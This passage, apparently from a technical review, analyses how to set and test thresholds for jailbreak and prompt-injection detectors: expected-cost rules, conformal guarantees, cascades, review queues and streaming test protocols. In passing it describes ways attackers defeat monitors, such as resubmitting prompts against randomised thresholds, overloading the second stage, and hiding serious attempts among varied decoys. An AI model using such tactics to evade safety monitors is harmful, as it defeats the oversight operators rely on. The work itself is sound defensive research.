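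A less extreme version considers only plausible shares. If the operator is confident that π lies between 0.05% and 1%, the worst case for both the middle and the strict threshold is 1%, because their losses rise with the share. The middle threshold has the lowest loss at 1%. The operator needs a credible upper limit on the share but no estimate of its usual value. If attempts are normally much rarer than that limit, ordinary users still face extra false alarms because the threshold was chosen for the upper limit.

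### Keeping several thresholds ready

Provost and Fawcett propose postponing the choice of threshold. They plot the TPR and FPR of every available classifier at every threshold and draw the convex hull, the outer boundary of the points. Only points on its upper left edge can ever have the lowest expected loss, so the operator keeps those settings and discards the rest.

Each combination of share and costs corresponds to a slope on this plot, equal to the bar for L given above. The best setting is the point where a line with that slope touches the hull. In one example, negative cases outnumber positive ones five to one. The slope is 5 if both mistakes cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. A different classifier is best in each case, and two of the four in the example are never best.

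When the share π or the costs change, the operator only has to calculate a new slope. It can also set a different threshold for each product, so that prompts from anonymous visitors are flagged more readily than those from business customers who rarely attempt jailbreaks. The same method can be used to check how much uncertainty about π matters. If every plausible value leads to the same threshold, there is no need to estimate π more precisely.

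The operator still needs a range for π to choose a setting now. The hull also depends on the error rates measured in testing. A new kind of jailbreak can lower the TPR far more at some settings than at others, so a setting the operator discarded may become the best.

Provost and Fawcett's method can reach any point between two settings on the hull by choosing between them at random for each request. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Google's Gemini models, prefer fixed thresholds, warning that attackers can resubmit a prompt until a randomised policy gives them a favourable decision.

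### Guarantees on one kind of error

Some methods guarantee a limit on the FPR or the miss rate without using π, because each rate depends on only one class. Conformal calibration does this by ranking a new prompt's score among those of calibration prompts. If a new benign prompt is exchangeable with 999 calibration prompts, meaning that their order carries no information, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. An operator who flags only prompts that rank in the top ten will therefore wrongly flag at most 1% of benign prompts, however poor the detector is.

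With a poor detector, meeting the guarantee means missing jailbreak attempts. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) tested five detectors (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard that resemble harmful requests. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

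Punjabi then gave each prompt its own threshold, based on the scores of its paraphrases. The FPR fell to 11–23%, but detection of JailbreakBench attacks also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of the attacks, while the other four detectors caught only 10–14%, so those four flagged attacks about as often as suspicious-looking harmless prompts.

The guarantee assumes that benign paraphrases are exchangeable. This assumption could fail if a language model writes the paraphrases and the detector reacts to the model's style.

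Conformal calibration does better when the detector separates the classes well. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies it to language models that classify emails. With Claude Sonnet 4, the FPR fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the TPR also fell by 6.3 percentage points. By the expected-cost formula, this trade is worthwhile at a share of 2% only if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. At a share of 0.1%, the limit is about 500 times.

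The guarantee in *ConformalGuard* also depends on exchangeability. The paper recommends freezing the whole detector, calibrating it on fresh legitimate examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. If the detector misses too many jailbreak attempts at the target false-positive rate, the operator should reject it.

Other methods limit missed attacks instead. *Conf-Guard* (2026) monitors multi-turn conversations and halts any whose score suggests a jailbreak has occurred. It calibrates the halting rule on malicious conversations alone, which gives an upper limit on the attack success rate. A guarantee over all conversations would be much weaker, because if 0.1% of conversations are malicious, at least 99.9% end without a jailbreak even with no defence.

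*Conf-Guard*'s guarantee limiting missed attacks requires the attacks in its calibration set to resemble future ones, for example because both come from the same pool of attackers. *Conf-Guard* also notes that a system could meet the guarantee by halting every conversation before it starts. A limit on missed attacks is therefore useful only alongside a measurement of the harm to benign users, just as a limit on the FPR is useful only alongside the TPR.

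Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, study a detector with no adjustable threshold, a general-purpose language model that answers "block" or "allow". They change its errors by rewriting its instructions, looking for a version that lets through as many benign requests as possible while keeping the miss rate below a limit α with a chosen confidence.

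One of their procedures, CPS, works as follows:

1. It writes 20 candidate sets of instructions using training data.
2. It tests each candidate on attacks it has kept aside and calculates an upper confidence limit for the miss rate, allowing for the fact that it is testing 20 candidates.
3. It discards every candidate whose limit exceeds α and picks the one that allows the most benign requests.

The allowance for multiple candidates increases the number of attacks needed for testing. With 90% confidence and α = 10%, a single candidate qualifies if it misses none of 22 attacks, but with 20 candidates it has to miss none of 51. CPS found no acceptable instructions in four of twelve prompt-injection tests. A second procedure, CRISP, succeeded in all twelve. It uses the test results to guide further rewriting, but limits how much information it gets from the held-out attacks.

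Every set of instructions that qualified stayed within its limit on new test data, but sometimes blocked many benign inputs. On BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in documents and emails, CRISP with gpt-4o-mini and α = 10% missed 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of benign inputs. Raising α to 20% increased missed attacks to 11% and reduced blocked benign inputs to 14%.

Results were better on Deepset, a smaller set that includes jailbreaks. With gpt-5.4-mini and α = 10%, CRISP missed 4% of attacks and blocked 6% of benign inputs. Even at those error rates, only about 1.6% of blocked requests would be attacks if attacks made up 0.1% of traffic.

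Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt. They tested repeated attempts separately on BIPIA, where the strictest CRISP instructions let through at most 7% of attacks when the attacker had 100 tries.

### What developers do

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's weapons safeguard. This prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version covering the same topics refused about 1.74% and let through fewer of a sample of the earlier attacks. Better training data and classifiers reduced both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold can't do. However, nobody had yet designed attacks specifically against the improved version.

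A further version, limited to chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. To set its thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations for the prompt and response classifiers. They chose the pair with the highest TPR on a set of jailbreaks, subject to three limits:

- The FPR on WildChat conversations of several turns could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.
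- The FPR on single WildChat prompts could be at most 5%.
- The FPR on OR-Bench could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

This is a fixed false-positive budget with separate limits for ordinary and difficult prompts. The jailbreak share plays no part in it.

In their later work, Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the safeguard. The table shows each version's compute relative to the oldest. A high-risk jailbreak is one that extracts detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

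| Version | Production traffic refused | Relative compute | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

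The savings in compute are large and clear, but the differences in robustness are less certain because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two, so finding one in the newest version is no evidence that it is safer.

Google's approach comes closer to the expected-cost formula. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates on their validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. Those weights are equivalent to

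(1 − π) × C_false / (π × C_miss) = 10.

If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, the weights imply that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but if they make up 1%, it is only as bad as about 10. Kramár and colleagues don't state a share, so the weights combine a judgement about how rare attacks are with one about how harmful they are.

They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which is like assuming that attacks are one-fifth as common. They changed the weight after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. The table gives results for the probe design they selected.

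| Weight on misses | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |

With the higher weight, the probe catches another 8.1% of short attacks and flags another 0.5% of ordinary prompts, a ratio of about 17. This agrees with the rule for L, which requires a ratio of 50 to justify the trade under the old weights but only 10 under the new ones. Part of the change may come from the probe itself, because the same weighted error was also used to choose the best of 100 training runs.

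### Two-stage screening

A two-stage system avoids some of this trade-off because its first stage, which uses little computation, only selects the requests that the better detector should check. A false alarm in the first stage only adds computation.

If a request has probability p of being a jailbreak attempt, the expected loss is p × C_miss for letting it through, (1 − p) × C_false for blocking it, and c for checking it again, assuming the second check makes no mistakes. With C_miss = 100, C_false = 1 and c = 0.01, checking again has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.01% and 99%. The first stage can therefore use a very low threshold for sending requests to the second check. The right threshold score still depends on the jailbreak share, because the same score corresponds to a lower p when attempts are rarer.

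In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. It used about 77% of the total compute because it ran on all traffic. The newest version starts with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses the protected model's calculations. For requests that the probe passes on, the final score combines the probe's score with the second classifier's.

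Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their cascade, which allows prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a Gemini model. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

The second stage's workload depends on the share of attempts in traffic. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, including 1,000 attempts, and the probe passes 55,000 requests to the second stage. If the probe catches 95% of attempts, a script that makes 8,640 attempts a day adds about 8,200 requests to the second stage, an increase of 15%. A campaign of 100,000 attempts a day adds 95,000, which makes the second stage's workload 2.7 times as large even though total traffic grows by only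 10%.

If the second stage can't keep up, the operator has to decide what happens to the requests waiting for it. Refusing them all would block about 5% of benign traffic. Letting them through would switch off the second stage during an attack, and an attacker could cause the overload deliberately.

### Human review

A human review queue fills much faster than an automated second stage. Suppose that each day a service receives a million benign requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts, and its staff can review 2,000 flags. The strict threshold produces 800 correct flags and 1,000 false alarms, which the staff can handle. The middle threshold has a lower expected cost at this share but produces nearly 11,000 flags.

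Provost and Fawcett include this limit in their method. If staff can handle K cases, P is the number of attempts and N is the number of benign requests, the operator should maximise the TPR subject to

TPR × P + FPR × N ≤ K.

When the script adds its 8,640 attempts a day, the share rises from 0.1% to almost 1%, and the strict threshold produces about 8,700 flags a day. According to the expected-cost rule, the operator should now lower the bar for L from about 10 to about 1. But to keep the review queue within 2,000 cases, the operator has to raise the bar instead, until it catches at most about a fifth of attempts.

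If the operator leaves the threshold alone, the backlog grows by about 6,700 cases a day and reaches about 20,000 after three days. Once the script stops, the staff can spare only 200 reviews a day, so clearing the backlog takes about 100 days. Most of the backlog comes from one script, so grouping near-identical prompts and reviewing a few from each group would save nearly all of that work. But an attacker who varies the wording enough to prevent grouping could still hide a few serious attempts among thousands of decoys.

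## What would a stable defence be, and how could one test for it?

An operator can't control the jailbreak share, so a defence that works equally well at any share would be valuable. Yu and colleagues call TIM "stable" across the shares they tried, but the word could mean at least five things: constant error rates, constant accuracy, constant precision, a limit on the number of successful jailbreaks and refused users, or quick recovery when traffic changes. A defence can have one of these properties without the others. Constant accuracy and constant precision are poor goals.

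### Constant error rates

Under label shift, every fixed detector has the same true-positive and false-positive rates at any share of jailbreak attempts. This includes a detector that flags requests at random, so constant rates don't show that a detector is good. They are useful because a tester can use them to calculate accuracy and precision at any share.

A sensible requirement for a learning defence is that its TPR doesn't fall and its FPR doesn't rise, whatever the share of jailbreak attempts in traffic. Its TPR shouldn't have to stay constant, because that would mean the defence had learned nothing. The same requirement suits a pooled monitor, which may catch more attempts when more related ones arrive.

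A constant flag rate is not the same as a stable defence, and it can hide a failure. If an operator keeps resetting the threshold so that the detector flags 1.1% of requests, and jailbreak attempts rise to 5% of requests, the detector can catch at most 22% of them. Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on detectors of hijacked agents. After moving the detectors to an unfamiliar domain, they used 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the old flag rate. One detector's FPR fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, but another caught only 12–27% of attacks when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

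### Constant accuracy

A detector's accuracy stays the same at every share of jailbreak attempts only if it is equally accurate on attempts and benign requests. A detector with a TPR of 95% would therefore need an FPR of 5%. Lowering its FPR to 1% would make it a better detector, but its accuracy would then vary with the share.

Accuracy can also stay nearly constant while a detector stops catching jailbreaks. When jailbreak attempts make up 0.1% of traffic, a fall in TPR from 95% to zero lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. A chart of a learning defence's accuracy would therefore look flat even if the defence had forgotten every jailbreak it had learned.

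### Constant precision

As the share of attacks in traffic approaches zero, so does a fixed detector's precision, unless its false-positive rate is exactly zero, which no finite test can establish. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, reports that a fine-tuned DeBERTa model has a precision of 89.3% when injections make up 10% of inputs, 43.1% at 1% and 7.0% at 0.1%. All three figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75, so they amount to one measurement of the detector, recalculated for three attack shares.

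An operator can slow the decline in precision by moving the threshold. The loose, middle and strict thresholds in the previous section reach a precision of 50% at jailbreak shares of about 9%, 1% and 0.12%. If the operator switches to the next stricter threshold when precision falls to 50%, at least half of the flags stay correct down to a share of about 0.12%, but the TPR drops from 99.9% to 80%. At lower shares, the operator needs an even stricter threshold or a better detector.

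A minimum precision is a better goal than a constant one. When half of all requests are jailbreak attempts, flagging every request gives a precision of 50%, so an operator who insisted on exactly 50% would have to block all ordinary users during such a heavy attack. A minimum makes sense when a flag leads to human review or a suspended account.

Precision also depends on what the benign traffic contains. At an attack share of 2%, Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression had a precision of 11.7% when all the other sessions were ordinary. When they were all "hard negatives" (harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks), precision was 3.9%. Precision would drop by about the same amount if the attack share fell by two thirds instead.

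### A limit on successful jailbreaks and refused users

Constant rates don't limit the number of people harmed. With an ASR of 4%, 1,000 attempts lead to 40 successful jailbreaks and 100,000 lead to 4,000. A fixed defence can cap the total only if something else, such as account suspension, limits the number of attempts. A learning defence can cap the total for each kind of attack if it learns to refuse that attack after a few successes, as TIM did in its tests.

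Refusals of ordinary users need a separate limit, because a system that refuses everyone has no successful jailbreaks. An over-refusal rate of 1.3% means 13,000 refusals per million benign requests, and the rate could rise if a defence keeps learning during a long period with few jailbreak attempts. The minimax threshold limits only a weighted combination of successful jailbreaks and wrongful refusals, so it can still allow many refusals.

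Limits on both counts are the most useful kind of stability, because they describe what happens to the operator and its users. To check them, a tester should count successes directly. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the unprotected model's attack success rate by the detector's miss rate, ASR × (1 − TPR). Suppose the unprotected model complies with 10 of 100 attempts and the detector misses 10 of the same 100. The formula gives one success, but the real number could be anything from zero to ten. The product is exact only if the detector misses effective attempts at the same rate as ineffective ones.

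### Quick recovery

A burst of jailbreak attempts does not change a fixed detector, so the detector has nothing to recover from. It will keep missing any prompt that it missed during the burst. Recovery matters for learning defences, pooled monitors and any system that resets its threshold based on traffic.

Yang and colleagues plot the fraction of jailbreaks that AdaptiveGuard catches over time in each new wave of attacks, which measures one side of recovery. A tester should also plot false alarms, since a defence that refused everything would seem to recover too. Evidence kept from an attack can cause false alarms for ordinary users afterwards. When Brown and colleagues had people attack an early version of their pooled monitor, ambiguous suspicious examples stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false alarms.

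Research on image classifiers that adapt during use suggests that timing needs its own test. According to *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024), researchers normally shuffle the images so that each batch contains a nearly equal number from every class. On a two-class dataset, all the adaptation methods did well on shuffled images, but when the images arrived sorted by class, only the methods that adjust the final classifier did better than a model that didn't adapt.

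### When reweighting is enough

If the detector is fixed and only the share of jailbreak attempts changes, the tester can measure TPR and FPR separately and put them into the earlier formulas. There is no need to run the detector on sampled mixtures, which would be less precise. If the mix of attack families or benign topics also changes, the tester can measure the rates for each group and take a weighted average. This works only for groups in the test data, so a new kind of jailbreak requires new measurements.

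A tester can check whether a detector is fixed by sending it the same prompts twice, in different orders and among different traffic. If some verdicts change, the system either has a memory or is partly random. To find out which, the tester can also repeat prompts without changing the surrounding traffic. Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 judgements with each of the two models they used for AlignmentCheck, and 97% of the verdicts agreed. Much lower agreement when the surrounding traffic changes would suggest that the system has a memory.

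Learning defences and pooled monitors need to be tested on whole simulated streams because earlier traffic changes their later decisions. Hu and Hooi define their problem as a stream of benign requests and jailbreak attempts, but they fill the rule memory with attacks alone and separately measure performance on exam questions and maths problems. They therefore do not test whether benign requests arriving between attacks would create wrong rules.

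### A test protocol

A test of a defence with memory could go as follows:

1. Choose all settings on separate data and write down what counts as a pass, for example at most ten successes per kind of attack and an over-refusal rate below 1%.
2. Collect benign prompts from real users and attempts from many attack families, including some that the defence has never seen.
3. Build streams with jailbreak shares of 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.
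4. At each share above zero, spread the attempts evenly in one version, concentrate them in bursts in another, and begin a third with a long quiet period.
5. Run each version in several random orders, starting the defence from the same state every time. Repeat the runs with learning or pooling switched off.
6. At regular intervals, copy the defence and test the copy on a fixed set of attempts and benign prompts. Testing the original would give it more examples to learn from.
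7. Report the numbers of attempts, successes, benign requests and refusals beside the rates, along with the number of wrong examples in memory.

The stream with no attempts shows the effect of false alarms alone. The 50% stream represents a flood of attacks and allows comparison with published results.

The benign prompts should come from real users because Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated prompts can produce several times the intended number of false alarms on real ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also recommends pairing each attack with harmless examples that look similar. For jailbreaks, the harmless examples could be innocent role-plays or requests to decode text.

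Real prompts can contain unlabelled jailbreaks, which is a problem when testing the lowest shares. The earlier estimates of how many jailbreaks Piet and colleagues missed in WildChat imply that about 500 to 2,700 attempts per million would remain after their cleaning. At a share of 0.01%, a tester adds only 100 attempts to a million-request stream, so most of the attempts in it would be unlabelled. To keep these from counting as false alarms, someone should read every request labelled benign that the defence flags or learns from. With an FPR of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 requests per million.

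*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, creates bursts by dividing a stream into time slots and drawing the fractions of each class that go into each slot from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A jailbreak tester could treat each attack family as a class. With 1,000 attempts from one family and ten slots, α = 10 puts about 100 attempts in each slot, give or take 30, while α = 0.1 usually puts most of them in one or two slots. The overall share of attempts stays the same, so any difference between the streams comes from timing.

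The test also needs a definition of failure. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses long streams in which some image classes are 25 to 250 times as common as others. It counts a run as collapsed if the model then misclassifies more than 95% of clean images. A jailbreak defence needs a much stricter criterion, because refusing even 5% of ordinary requests would make a chatbot unpleasant to use.

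### Fixed attempts or fixed requests

A tester can lower the share of jailbreak attempts by keeping the same attempts and adding benign requests, or by replacing some attempts with benign requests. The table shows how much the resulting streams differ.

| Jailbreak share | Requests needed for 1,000 attempts | Attempts in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
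| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 10 |

Adding benign traffic while keeping the number of jailbreak attempts constant tests whether the extra traffic weakens the defence against the same attacks. A defence that learns from traffic gets the same number of real examples whatever the share of attempts, but more false alarms when that share is low. A pooled monitor gets the same evidence mixed with more benign material.

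Keeping the total number of requests constant tests how well the defence would protect a service over its next 100,000 requests. In this test, a low share of jailbreak attempts also gives the defence fewer attempts to learn from, so ASR rises, as it did in the earlier calculation for TIM.

To simulate a burst at a real service, the tester should instead keep the benign traffic constant and add jailbreak attempts. Total traffic then rises along with the share of attempts, as it would when someone starts running an attack script.

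### How many requests a test needs

If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign requests, the tester can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 0.1%. A detector with a rate of exactly 0.1% would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

But requiring zero false alarms also rejects many good detectors. One with a true FPR of 0.03% would raise at least one false alarm in 59% of such tests. A larger test can allow a few:

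| False alarms | Benign requests needed to show that FPR is below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Showing that the false-positive rate (FPR) is below 0.01% would take ten times as many requests. Tehabsim and colleagues' evaluation sets of real users' prompts each contained 500. Five false alarms in 500 would be consistent with a true FPR from 0.3% to 2.3%.

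If the detector catches 95% of 1,000 independent attempts, the estimated TPR has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But attempts from the same family aren't independent. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, MTK's detection rate on Llama-3 averages 74% over twelve attack families. This average has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling a limited number of prompts in each family. If the twelve families are a random sample of the attacks a service might face, the standard error is about 8 points. Adding new families would improve the estimate much more than adding prompts from the same families.

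An early mistake by a learning defence can affect every later decision, so each stream counts as one independent result. If a result varies between randomly ordered streams with a standard deviation of s, its average has a margin of error of about 1.2s over five streams and 0.7s over ten.

A full test would take a long time. Testing one request order at each of the five nonzero shares, with 1,000 jailbreak attempts per stream, takes about 11 million requests. Yu and colleagues' unprotected Llama-2 took about seven seconds per request. At that speed, a million requests would take more than 80 days, and a defence that updates before each new request can't process them in parallel.

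### Cheaper designs

TIM and the rule memory of Hu and Hooi change only when they flag a request as a jailbreak. A tester can therefore screen a million benign requests in parallel with the initial version of the defence and keep only those it flags. At an FPR of 0.1% and a share of 0.1%, this shortens the stream from a million requests to about 2,000. Updates may change which requests the defence flags, so the tester has to repeat the screening from time to time. The shortcut doesn't work for pooled monitors, because unflagged benign requests also change their clusters.

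With a pooled monitor, the tester can save each request's embedding and suspicion score and reuse them for every order of requests. Brown and colleagues used stored scores to evaluate their standard monitor at many thresholds, but they had to replay the traffic for every setting of the pooled monitor. Both the clustering and the evidence that the second model reads depend on the order of requests.

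Testing only high shares and extrapolating to low ones also saves effort, but it can overestimate recall. In one run on groups of accounts that copy a model, Khilar measured recall of 5% at a share of 0.5%. Extrapolating from the fall in recall between shares of 20% and 5%, with the same drop for each fourfold reduction in share, would have given about 38%.

Repeating benign prompts to fill a long stream is also risky. WildChat has about 2.7 million user messages, far fewer than a stream of 10 million requests needs. A learning defence could memorise the repeated prompts. A pooled monitor could misclassify them as a coordinated campaign, or discard them as duplicates and so process less benign traffic than the tester intended.

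An operator can avoid that shortage by running a silent copy of the defence on live traffic and adding known jailbreak attempts. The benign requests are then real and up to date. But the operator doesn't know which live requests are jailbreaks, and can't test a share of jailbreaks lower than the one already in its traffic.

### Which parts of the protocol researchers have tried

The table compares four tests of defences with memory. Neither Piet and colleagues nor Hu and Hooi varied the share of jailbreak attempts, but their tests include other parts of the protocol.

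| Test | Jailbreak shares | Timing | Benign material | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 50% in the main tests; others in a plot | One sequence of changing attacks | Curated questions and instructions | One result per setting |
| Brown and colleagues | About 9% and 1% of conversations, with the same number of attacks | Attacks inserted at random | Recorded agent and web-chat sessions, mostly on benchmark tasks | Five benign samples |
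| Piet and colleagues | About 17% overall | Ten months in date order, with at least ten jailbreaks a day | Real users' prompts | Ten training seeds in the main test, all with the same order |
| Hu and Hooi | Attacks only | Fixed order, in batches of 20 | Benchmarks, scored separately | One order per kind of attack |

Brown and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of extra benign traffic, and Piet and colleagues come closest to testing realistic prompts and gradual change. None of the four papers reports a test in which a long quiet period is followed by a burst of jailbreak attempts.

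The easiest missing test to add would use a stream of only benign requests, because it requires no jailbreaks. The tester could run a defence that learns from traffic on 100,000 such requests, and test copies of it on the same 3,000 benign prompts before and after. If the over-refusal rate starts at about 1%, 3,000 prompts are enough to detect a rise of roughly half a percentage point.
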